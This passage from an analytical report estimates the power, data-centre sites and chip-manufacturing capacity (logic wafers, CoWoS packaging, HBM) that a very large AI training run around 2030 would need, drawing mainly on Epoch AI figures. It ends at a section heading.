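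Some published rates already include the switch to 8-bit arithmetic. EPRI's high estimate of 52% a year combines 33% from better chips with a doubling over five years from lower precision. Using that rate and also halving the chip count for 8-bit training would count the same saving twice.

Data on actual sites allow a more direct check. The next table divides each site's IT power, from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI's estimate of its computing capacity. The last column compares the result with 1,421 W for an H100.

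| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent | Gain over the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, planned for 2028 | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million | 1,130 | 1.3x |
| Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | 824 MW | 1.0 million | 820 | 1.7x |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 946 MW | 1.5 million | 630 | 2.3x |
| Meta Hyperion, planned for 2028 | 1,632 MW | 3.7 million | 440 | 3.2x |

The ratios are rough. About 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and some capacity figures are projections from June 2026. New Carlisle has the smallest gain, probably because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips.

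The two sites with Nvidia chips suggest that the best hardware of 2026 was about twice as efficient as the H100. To reach a fourfold gain over the H100 by mid-2030, efficiency would have to rise 17% a year from Colossus 2's level or 27% a year from Abilene's. But a developer buys its chips over several years, so its average chip is less efficient than its newest. If the average lags by a year, the required rates rise to 25% and 39%, which almost exactly match the range of the historical estimates. A fourfold gain is therefore a reasonable central assumption, but not a cautious one. If chips stayed at Colossus 2's level, the example run would need 27 GW.

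The developer would also have to use its newer sites, because the world's AI chips in late 2025 were on average no more efficient than the H100. Worldwide AI capacity was then about 30 GW, and chip makers had sold 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents, which works out to 1.5 to 1.9 kW for each one.

Little of the future efficiency gain can come from the buildings. EPRI estimates that eliminating cooling and conversion losses would save Google about 9% of its power, and less efficient cloud companies about 20%. Eliminating the overhead within servers would at most double efficiency. Chips have more room to improve. By one estimate, their theoretical limit is 50 to 1,000 times the efficiency of 2023 processors.

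### Forecasts for the largest run of 2030

Three studies have projected how much power frontier training will need in 2030.

| Study | Starting point | How power grows | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024) | 27 MW for Llama 3.1 405B | 5,000 times the compute, with 24-fold savings | 6 GW |
| Epoch AI and EPRI (2025) | About 80 MW at the start of 2025 | 2.2 to 2.9 times a year | 4–16 GW |
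| Pilz and colleagues (2025) | 300 MW for Colossus 1 in March 2025 | Doubles every year | 9 GW |

The 2024 study started with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4e25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 W each, those chips needed 27 MW. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit training to double the work per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The larger run would therefore draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or a little under 6 GW.

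The 2025 study for EPRI used growth rates instead:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

With historical rates of 4, 1.26 and 1.4, power grows about 2.3-fold a year. For its forecast, Epoch AI assumed compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, efficiency by 33 to 52%, and run lengths by only 10 to 20%. It then sampled many combinations of these rates and found median power growth of 2.6-fold a year, which would turn 80 MW into about 9.5 GW after five years.

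But the three rates may not be independent, because a limit on run length could slow compute growth instead of speeding up power growth. Epoch AI also says that the forecast doesn't model limits on electricity supply, and that growth at the upper end may not be feasible.

Pilz and colleagues projected the largest machine rather than the largest training run. They extended separate trends in chip numbers, cost and power from Colossus 1, and arrived at 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW in June 2030. Each chip would be about ten times as fast as an H100 and need 4.5 kW, including its share of the overheads. The 9 GW figure is close to EPRI's median mostly by coincidence. Their projection starts with nearly four times as much power, because the largest machines have usually been much bigger than the largest runs required, but its slower growth rate cancels that difference by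 2030.

The forecasts agree more closely when scaled to the same amount of compute. Scaling the 6 GW estimate from 2e29 to 5e29 FLOP gives about 14 GW. The machine that Pilz and colleagues describe would complete 2.8e29 FLOP in 200 days of 8-bit training at 40% utilisation, so the example run would need about 16 GW. Applying the EPRI method to a 1000-fold increase over five years, starting from the 150 MW used for Grok 3 and Grok 4, gives 7 to 22 GW, with a central value of 13 GW. Epoch AI researchers worked on all three studies, which share much of their data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

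### The largest sites and how fast they grow

In November 2026 Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest AI data centre by power, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity, because its chips do more work per watt. The 99 large sites Epoch AI covers had a combined facility capacity of 20.4 GW, so the example run would need three-quarters as much power as all of them together.

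According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power is therefore growing 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, which implies that computing capacity per watt improves by about 43% a year.

With a PUE of 1.2, the example run needs about 12.8 GW of IT power. That is 3.6 doublings above New Carlisle's level, so a single site would reach it in about November 2029 if the trend continued.

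Sites under construction are below that trend. These are the largest that Epoch AI lists:

| Site | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

If the capacity of the largest site doubled every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 GW by May 2028, but the largest site planned for that spring is Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2.3 GW. Those plans imply a doubling every 16 months, and at that pace a single site wouldn't reach 12.8 GW until late 2031. The five sites together would have 9.1 GW, and five different groups of companies would control them.

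This comparison probably understates what will exist, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has started.

### How much of the total could one run take?

Forecasts of total US AI capacity in 2030 have risen quickly. Epoch AI's 2024 study put it at about 30 GW, and the EPRI study raised this to more than 50 GW a year later. The EPRI forecast assumed 10 GW worldwide in 2025, but Epoch AI later estimated that worldwide capacity had reached 30 GW by the end of that year. By July 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) put US demand at up to 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continued. For comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

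The 2024 study assumed that the best-supplied developer could get 33% of US capacity and use 80% of that, or 26% of the total, for one training run. At that share, the example run would require about 59 GW of US AI capacity, well below Ostrovsky's figure. But at the 5% share used in the chip estimates, a run would get 5 GW of 100 GW, enough for about 1.6e29 FLOP in 200 days.

Power also limits the chip projections for the end of 2029. Even at four times the H100's efficiency, the 756 million H100-equivalents in the fastest projection would need 321 GW, and the 200 million in the slowest would need 85 GW.

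The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030, which is closer to the slow case. If capacity grew at the same rate, it would rise from 30 GW to roughly 90 GW. The projection may be too low, as earlier forecasts were. If it is right, though, developers won't be able to power as many chips as recent sales growth implies, and the example run would need about a sixth of the world's AI capacity.

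### Construction, grid connections and generation

In December 2026, a developer had three and a half years before a 200-day run would have to start. The table compares this with the time each part of the power supply takes.

| What has to be built or delivered | Typical time | Ready by June 2030? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre with 1 GW of facility power | 1 to 3.6 years | Yes, unless it is among the slowest |
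| Gas or solar plant | Under 2 years | Yes |
| Large transformers | Up to 2 years | Yes |
| Grid connection for a new US power plant | About 5 years | No |
| Power station above 3 GW | About 5 years | No |
| Long-distance transmission line | About 10 years | No |

The construction times for data centres come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images and permits, and usually assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Some of the times were projections, including one that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW in February 2026, after only 12 months. In April the site had about 560,000 H100-equivalents, which at its later efficiency implies roughly 0.35 GW of IT power, so it missed that date by at least two months.

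The other figures are from Epoch AI's 2024 study, and some waits may have grown longer since. The IEA said bottlenecks were tightening in 2025, although data centres still used 17% more electricity than the year before.

Connecting to the grid is the hardest part to speed up. Ostrovsky reports that a shortage of connection points has held AI companies back, and that many have responded by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way, but the example run would need about 110 times as much power. On-site generation can also cause local opposition. In Memphis, xAI's turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nearby levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked after they were installed.

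The United States has added generation fast enough before. It installed a net 25 GW of gas plants a year between 2000 and 2010, so 15 GW is about seven months of additions at that pace. At the 2024 price of about $900 per kilowatt, 15 GW of gas plants would cost around $14 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the chips.

Data centres could also use the existing grid better. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that data centres could free up 76 GW on the US grid if they partly shut down at those peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. For a 200-day run, 0.25% amounts to 12 hours of full operation. Few data centres do this so far, because pausing a large training cluster is technically difficult, but the estimate suggests that some of the shortage occurs only at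 peak hours.

### Is there enough gas for 100 GW?

*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that US natural gas could power a 100 GW training cluster by about 2030. Aschenbrenner estimates that this would take 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months if each drilled three a month. He estimates that the gas power plants would cost about $100 billion.

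The essay's own inputs give more wells. Running 100 GW for a day takes 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours. At 0.13 kilowatt-hours per cubic foot of gas, that requires 18.5 billion cubic feet a day. A new well produces about 10 million cubic feet a day, so the cluster would need about 1,850 wells, and 40 rigs would take 15 months to drill them. More efficient power plants would reduce this to about 1,440 wells, and simpler generators would raise it to 2,400.

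Replacing exhausted wells would take much more drilling than Aschenbrenner estimates. A well yields about 20 billion cubic feet of gas over its lifetime, and the cluster would burn about 555 billion a month, so drillers would have to add 28 wells a month, which takes nine rigs. His figures are two wells and one rig. Nine rigs is still a small fraction of the roughly 80 that were working in the Marcellus, a large gas field around Pennsylvania, as recently as 2019.

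The conclusion about drilling still holds after these corrections, with ample margin for the example run. That run's 15 GW would require about 280 wells and 4% of the shale gas the United States produced in 2020. The 100 GW figure is too high for the cluster Aschenbrenner describes, because it assumes 1 kW for each of 100 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 already needs less than 1 kW per H100-equivalent, and Aschenbrenner's cluster would need only 43 GW if its chips were four times as efficient as the H100.

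The argument is less convincing about the equipment above ground. Aschenbrenner calls turbines and generators the harder part, but gives no figure for manufacturing capacity. At the record pace of the 2000s, building 100 GW of gas plants would take four years. Pipelines could be another obstacle. In 2024 the chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, argued that renewable power might be more practical for data centres because pipelines are hard to build.

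### Training across several sites

A single 15 GW site would draw more than twice what the largest US power plant can produce (about 7 GW). It would also draw more power than Epoch AI expected all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the country's main hub, to have by 2030. A developer could avoid needing this much power in one place by spreading the training run over several sites, each with its own supply.

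This is possible because a model learns from its data in large batches, which can be split among sites. Each site processes its part of a batch using its own copy of the model, and the sites then combine the resulting adjustments so that every copy stays the same. The sites need to exchange data only once per batch, but they all have to wait for the exchange to finish.

Epoch AI calculated how much this waiting would limit a run, assuming an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre that connects data centres across the United States. Light in fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so one trip around the loop takes 55 milliseconds. Each exchange needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for 240 million exchanges. With one exchange per batch of 60 million tokens, the model could train on about 1.4e16 tokens, enough for a run of 6e31 FLOP. The example run is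 less than a hundredth of that size, so distance alone wouldn't prevent it.

Bandwidth, the amount of data that the links carry per second, is a tighter limit. The sites have to send an adjustment for every parameter around the loop twice. For a model with 16 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, a single 2024 network switch carrying 51.2 terabits per second would take about five seconds to do this. That would limit a 300-day run to 3e28 FLOP. But data centres can use many switches in parallel, and switches are improving. Epoch AI expected links of 4 to 20 petabits (thousands of terabits) per second by 2030, which would support runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

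The example run is just above the bottom of that range. By the common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, it would train a model with 65 trillion parameters on 1.3e15 tokens. At 60 million tokens per batch, it would have to process a batch every 0.8 seconds to finish in 200 days. Each exchange between sites would move about one petabit, which takes 0.26 seconds at 4 petabits per second, plus 0.11 seconds for the distance. That adds up to 0.37 seconds, which fits within the 0.8 seconds per batch, but the chips would be idle for nearly half the time unless the sites did most of the exchange while still computing. Larger batches would leave more time between exchanges, though nobody knows how large they can get before the model learns less from each token.

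Developers already split smaller training runs across several sites. Google DeepMind has trained Gemini models across data centres in different metropolitan areas, and Google has reportedly built clusters with sites 15 to 50 miles apart. OpenAI reportedly used several sites for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Long-distance training needs extensive fibre links and wastes some computing time, so developers have little reason to try it while single sites can still grow.

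If the example run were divided among a dozen sites, each would need about 1.3 GW, roughly New Carlisle's facility power in November 2026. OpenAI's Stargate programme is the current plan closest to this. Epoch AI projected in April 2026 that Stargate would exceed 9 GW by 2029 across Abilene and six other US sites. If OpenAI filled all seven sites with chips four times as efficient as the H100 and devoted them to a single run for 200 days, that run could reach about 3e29 FLOP.

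## How much chip-factory capacity would it use?

The simplest version of the example run needs 145 million H100s. Making them would take almost all the advanced logic wafers the world produced in 2025, about five times that year's output of high-bandwidth memory and nine times its output of advanced packaging. The more efficient version needs 36 million H100s, which would take about a quarter of 2025's wafer output, 1.3 times its memory output and 2.2 times its packaging output. These figures don't rule out the run, because a developer can use chips from several years of production and all three supplies are growing.

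### From wafer to die

A chip factory, or fab, builds dozens of copies of the same circuit on each 300 mm logic wafer and then cuts the wafer into dies. Almost all leading accelerators use dies from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC names its manufacturing processes after lengths in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. The H100 uses a version of the 5 nm process, and Google's TPUv7 uses 3 nm.

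A standard approximation gives the number of dies on a wafer:

dies per wafer = πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's usable diameter and A is one die's area. The first term divides the wafer's usable area by the area of one die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI leaves out a 3 mm strip at the rim, which makes d 294 mm. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, the H100's die measures 814 mm², so the formula gives 83 − 23, or 60 dies.

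Some of those dies have defects. Yields on advanced processes are typically 50 to 85%, and large dies do worse because each one is more likely to contain a flaw. At 70%, 42 of the 60 dies work. A few more go to waste later, because a failure in packaging ruins the die inside the package. Epoch AI combines these losses in one formula:

wafers = accelerators / (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

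With a packaging yield of 97%, one wafer provides about 41 H100s. The example run would need 3.6 million wafers if it used 145 million chips, or 0.88 million if it used 36 million. The world produced about 3.8 million wafers on 3 nm and 5 nm processes in 2025.

Die yield is the least certain of these inputs, because neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes it. For Nvidia's B200, whose dies are almost as large as the H100's, Epoch AI uses a range of 40 to 70%. At a 40% yield, the 36 million chips would need 1.5 million wafers.

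An outside projection suggests that 70% is reasonable. Shilov reports in *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* that Morgan Stanley expected the B200 to take 220,000 wafers that year. Each B200 contains two dies, so the formula gives 4.5 million GPUs from those wafers. Epoch AI's cost estimate assumes 4.5 to 5 million for the whole Blackwell generation.

### Packaging and memory

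A logic die needs a constant supply of data, so TSMC places it next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. This packaging process is called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The interposers are cut from separate 300 mm wafers, so the industry measures packaging capacity in CoWoS wafers per month.

The H100's interposer is much larger than its logic die because it also has room for six memory stacks. The die takes up 814 mm², and Epoch AI allows 11 × 11 mm for each stack, for a total of 1,540 mm², or about 1,600 mm² with small gaps. The dies-per-wafer formula then gives 26 packages per wafer. At a 97% yield, 36 million H100s need 1.4 million CoWoS wafers.

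Memory is easier to count in dollars, because the published figures for the HBM market are in dollars. The formula is:

HBM spending = accelerators × gigabytes per accelerator × price per gigabyte / packaging yield

An H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that the B200's memory costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte, with a central value of $15. At $15 per gigabyte, the HBM for 36 million H100s would cost about $43 billion. The true figure may be somewhat lower because the H100 uses an older generation of memory.

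Newer chips need less packaging for the same computing power. Packaging a B200 costs about $1,100, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Epoch AI elsewhere prices a CoWoS packaging wafer for this type of chip at $17,000. Dividing that by $1,100 gives about 15 good packages per wafer. Each B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so a wafer of B200s provides about 38 H100-equivalents, compared with about 25 for a wafer of H100s.

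The table compares four versions of the run with world supply in 2025, assuming a 70% die yield throughout. The figures in brackets show how many years of supply, at the 2025 rate, each version would use.

| Chips for the run | Logic wafers | CoWoS wafers | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 million H100s | 3.6 million (0.9) | 5.8 million (9) | $179 billion (5.1) |
| 36 million H100s | 0.88 million (0.2) | 1.4 million (2.2) | $45 billion (1.3) |
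| 14 million B200s | 0.69 million (0.2) | 0.93 million (1.4) | $42 billion (1.2) |
| 14 million B300s | 0.69 million (0.2) | 0.93 million (1.4) | $62 billion (1.8) |
| World supply in 2025 | 3.8 million | 0.64 million | $35 billion |

The B300 is Nvidia's successor to the B200. It is about as fast at 8-bit arithmetic but has 288 GB of memory instead of the B200's 192 GB. As a result, its scarcest input is memory rather than packaging.

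### Why packaging and memory run short before logic

The difference comes from who else buys each component. Phones, PCs and networking equipment all use advanced logic dies, so TSMC had a large business in them before demand for AI chips rose sharply. HBM and CoWoS have few customers outside AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only 10% of its advanced logic capacity.

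These shares can also be used to check the table. The world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and 36 million is 2.7 times that. Multiplying each share by 2.7 gives 0.3 years of logic, 2.3 years of packaging and 2.4 years of memory. The memory figure is well above the table's 1.2 to 1.8 years, partly because the 2025 total includes components for chips that did not reach customers that year. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, and it had earlier written off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that US export rules stopped it from selling to China. Many of the chips that did sell also had more memory relative to their speed than a B200. The table's figures are therefore closer to a best case.

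AI companies can also outbid other buyers for logic wafers. The logic dies make up less than 15% of a B200's production cost, and the finished chip sells for $30,000 to $40,000. If the price of a wafer doubled, the B200 would cost about $900 more to make, which Nvidia could easily absorb. A phone maker would find a doubled wafer price much harder to accept. One customer has dominated an advanced process before, when Apple took around 90% of TSMC's 3 nm production in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Outbidding other buyers would gain AI companies much less extra packaging and memory, because AI chips already use nearly all of both.

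### How Epoch AI estimates the shares

TSMC doesn't publish the number of wafers it sells, but it reports revenue for each process. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. Epoch AI divides this by an estimated price of $20,000 per wafer to get 400,000 wafers, then divides by TSMC's roughly 90% share of world capacity to get 445,000 worldwide. The same method gives 640,000 wafers at 5 nm.

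SemiAnalysis put TSMC's 3 nm shipments in that quarter at 385,000 wafers, and its figures for the whole year are about 7% below Epoch AI's. The difference could come from Epoch AI's assumption of a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer. If TSMC charged more on average, its revenue corresponds to fewer wafers, and AI's share of them is larger.

TSMC doesn't disclose packaging capacity either, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates. To estimate the size of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it divides a supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share. It then checks the result against annual totals from Micron, one of the three main producers, which put the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

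To estimate how much capacity the chip designers used, Epoch AI multiplies its estimates of chip sales by the quantity of each component in a chip. It then shifts the result back in time, because TSMC finishes a logic die about ten weeks before the chip is sold and starts packaging it about eight weeks before. It also adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold.

The result depends on the assumed delay. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI assumed a 16-week delay for logic, so it compared the chips of 2025 with an earlier period, when TSMC produced fewer wafers. AI's share of advanced logic was therefore about 12% instead of 10%. The same estimate put AI's shares of both packaging and memory above 90%.

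Other analysts, using their own methods, reach numbers similar to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The research firm TrendForce estimates that Nvidia bought 68% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 69%. The estimates of Google's CoWoS use in 2025 differ more, with JP Morgan at 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI at 81,000. JP Morgan's figure covers everything made through Broadcom, which may include chips for other companies.

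### How the shortage moved from packaging to memory

Packaging was the first component to run short. In the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, the four designers used 98 to 99% of all CoWoS capacity. TSMC nearly doubled that capacity during 2025, and the designers' share fell to 83 to 86% for the rest of the year.

Memory then became scarcer. The four designers used 64% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024 and 97% a year later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes this to rising US demand and a collapse in Chinese demand. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before new US export controls took effect, including about 7 million stacks from Samsung in December 2024. After the controls cut off those sales, US designers used that supply for their new chips, which contained much more memory. HBM's share of spending on AI chip components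 rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the largest HBM supplier, and for the lithography machines that go in them.

Packaging was plentiful only briefly. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that CoWoS capacity was still "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September, TSMC was also short of 3 nm and 2 nm capacity (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). AI chips were by then moving to the newer processes. Nvidia's Rubin generation uses 3 nm, where it competes with Apple for a smaller pool of wafers. The roughly 390,000 wafers used for AI chips in 2025 were 10% of the combined 3 nm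 and 5 nm output, but would have been 27% of the 3 nm output alone.

### How fast packaging can grow

Estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity have risen quickly. The figures for 2026 to 2028 are forecasts and reported plans.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–140,000 |
| 2027 | 200,000, possibly 240,000–260,000 |
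| 2028 | 260,000 |

The range for 2026 is wide because forecasts changed during the year. Epoch AI used 90,000 to 110,000. In July, Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese report that TSMC had planned for 110,000 but would exceed 130,000. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reported that the brokerage Mizuho had raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000.

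*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) describes the 200,000 figure as market chatter. Industry optimists hope for 240,000 to 260,000 that year. The Korean news site iNews24 reports that 260,000 is under discussion for the end of 2028, a year later than the optimists hope.

Worldwide sales in 2025 were about 13 million H100-equivalents, and capacity was 0.64 million CoWoS wafers, or about 21 H100-equivalents per wafer. The move from the H100 to the B200 raised computing power per CoWoS wafer by roughly 20% a year. The next table converts these plans into computing power. It assumes that this growth rate continues and that capacity reaches 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, 200,000 at the end of 2027 and 260,000 at the end of 2028, then stops growing.

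| Year | CoWoS wafers | H100-equivalents per wafer | H100-equivalents produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.2 million | 25 | 30 million |
| 2027 | 2.0 million | 30 | 59 million |
| 2028 | 2.8 million | 36 | 98 million |
| 2029 | 3.1 million | 43 | 133 million |

The 2026 figure is almost the same as the 29 million in the sales projection. Adding all four years to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 gives 340 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. A run using 36 million of them would take 11% of that total, and one using 51 million would take 15%.

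This total is between the two slower sales projections, which reached 200 million and 455 million. The fastest projection, in which sales grow 2.5-fold a year, would require about 880,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2029, more than three times the capacity under discussion for the end of 2028. Twofold annual growth would require about 450,000.

Plans for packaging capacity in 2029 could still change. Suppliers need at least seven to nine months to deliver equipment after TSMC orders it, so orders placed in mid-2028 could add capacity in 2029. In July 2026 equipment makers were waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders for 2027, and some worried about delivering on time.

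TSMC has also got more from each wafer by wasting fewer packages, but it has little room left to improve. Many packages failed early in Blackwell's production, and Epoch AI modelled yields from 65 to 95%. By May 2026, yields were above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). The improvement also saved memory and logic dies.

Other companies could supply some of the packaging. Intel has a competing process called EMIB, and independent packaging firms that work with TSMC are expanding. The table includes only TSMC's capacity, so total capacity could be higher.

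### How fast memory can grow

At $15 per gigabyte, the $35 billion HBM market of 2025 corresponds to about 2.3 billion gigabytes. Gigabytes are a better unit than dollars for projecting supply, because a shortage raises prices without producing more memory.

Epoch AI cited two growth forecasts in 2024. One analyst firm expected memory production volume to grow 45% a year from 2023 to 2028, and SK Hynix expected demand to grow 60% a year, probably measured in revenue. If production grows 45% a year, manufacturers will make about 26 billion gigabytes from 2026 through 2029, and if it grows 60% a year, they will make 35 billion. Fourteen million B300s contain 4 billion gigabytes, so the example run would use 12 to 16% of that production.

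If every accelerator had as much memory relative to its speed as the B300, the same supply would be enough for 225 to 300 million H100-equivalents. Including those already sold, the total would be 245 to 320 million by the end of 2029, a little below the packaging estimate.

Both forecasts date from 2024 and may be too low. The market nearly doubled in value in 2025, and producers can convert lines that make ordinary computer memory, as they did for much of their growth in 2024. On the other hand, each generation of accelerators may need more memory for the same computing power. The H100 has 80 GB. Per H100-equivalent, the B200 has about 76 GB, but the B300 has 114 GB. If the chips of 2029 had 150 GB per H100-equivalent, the memory produced from 2026 to 2029 would be enough for 170 to 230 million H100-equivalents.

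A developer could train on chips with less memory, but it would then have to split the model across more of them, and it would probably want to use the same chips to serve customers afterwards.

### How fast logic can grow

Epoch AI estimates that world production of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers grew from about 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. Some of that growth may have come from fabs that were partly idle in early 2024, so capacity probably grew more slowly than output.

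TSMC has since told suppliers about further expansion, according to the iNews24 report *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026).

| Process | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm, wafers per month | 120,000–130,000 | 180,000 | 210,000 |
| 2 nm, wafers per month | – | 90,000 | 110,000 |

The starting point matches the 133,000 wafers a month estimated from TSMC's 3 nm revenue for late 2025. By mid-2027 the two processes together would produce 320,000 wafers a month, or 3.8 million a year, the same as the world's 3 nm and 5 nm output in 2025. Not all of this is extra capacity, because TSMC is converting some 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers.

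AI's share of these wafers will have to rise sharply. In 2025, each logic wafer used for AI provided about 34 H100-equivalents. If that number also rises 20% a year, as chips move to denser processes, it will reach about 71 in 2029. Packaging would allow 133 million H100-equivalents that year, which would require 1.9 million logic wafers, half of the planned 3 nm and 2 nm output. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they would require 6.4 million wafers, more than 1.6 times that output.

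Other AI hardware adds to the demand for advanced wafers. Mizuho raised its forecasts for TSMC because AI was driving up demand for ordinary server processors, which also need these wafers. In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expected advanced logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years, and the shortage at 3 nm and 2 nm that autumn suggests this had already begun.

### How long a new fab takes and what it costs

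In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* and Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) both report that production should start in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. TSMC may have prepared the site beforehand, and a company without its experience would probably need longer.

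The example run depends on chips sold by the end of 2029, so their logic dies have to leave the fab about ten weeks earlier, by mid-October. If a new fab takes 18 months to begin production, TSMC would have to approve it by about April 2027 to get a full year of output in time. The deadline is probably earlier, because a new fab also needs months to reach full production. After that deadline, extra logic wafers for this run would have to come from existing fabs, through conversions, better yields or other customers giving up their share.

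Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay Situational Awareness estimates that a large TSMC fab with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month costs around $20 billion. Such a fab could make the dies for the example run in seven to nine months. Aschenbrenner argues that producing hundreds of millions of AI GPUs a year would take dozens of these fabs, and that the total cost, including memory and packaging plants, could exceed $1 trillion.

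"Dozens" looks too high for most of that range. A fab producing 100,000 wafers a month makes 1.2 million a year, enough for about 24 million GPUs with two large dies each. Three hundred million GPUs a year would take about 12 fabs, and two dozen fabs would make almost 600 million. According to the essay's own table, AI chips in 2030 would use four times the leading-edge capacity of 2024. Epoch AI estimated that capacity at 2.2 million wafers a year, and four times that is the output of about seven such fabs.

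The price, however, looks too low. TSMC planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, of which 70 to 80%, or $42 billion to $51 billion, was for advanced processes. Its 3 nm capacity was due to grow by about 55,000 wafers a month that year. If nearly all of its 90,000 wafers a month at 2 nm were also new, the total increase was about 145,000. That puts the cost at $29 billion to $35 billion for every 100,000 wafers a month. The comparison is rough because some of the money spent in 2026 pays for capacity that opens later. At those prices, 12 fabs would cost about $350 billion to $420 billion, so a total near $1 trillion remains plausible once memory, packaging and networking are included.

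TSMC is building outside Taiwan too. It has announced a $100 billion expansion in Arizona with at least four more 2 nm fabs, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026).

Elon Musk has proposed a factory called Terafab to rival TSMC, which Chen (2026) discusses in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, an analysis of how TSMC's lead in technology and scale is increasing its bargaining power. If Terafab matched one of TSMC's large fabs by the start of 2029, a year of its output could provide the logic for about 60 million H100-equivalents, more than the example run needs. But it would have to develop or license an advanced process and raise its yields in about two years, and it would still need to secure HBM and packaging for the dies. It would be safer to leave Terafab out of the supply for 2030.

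### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

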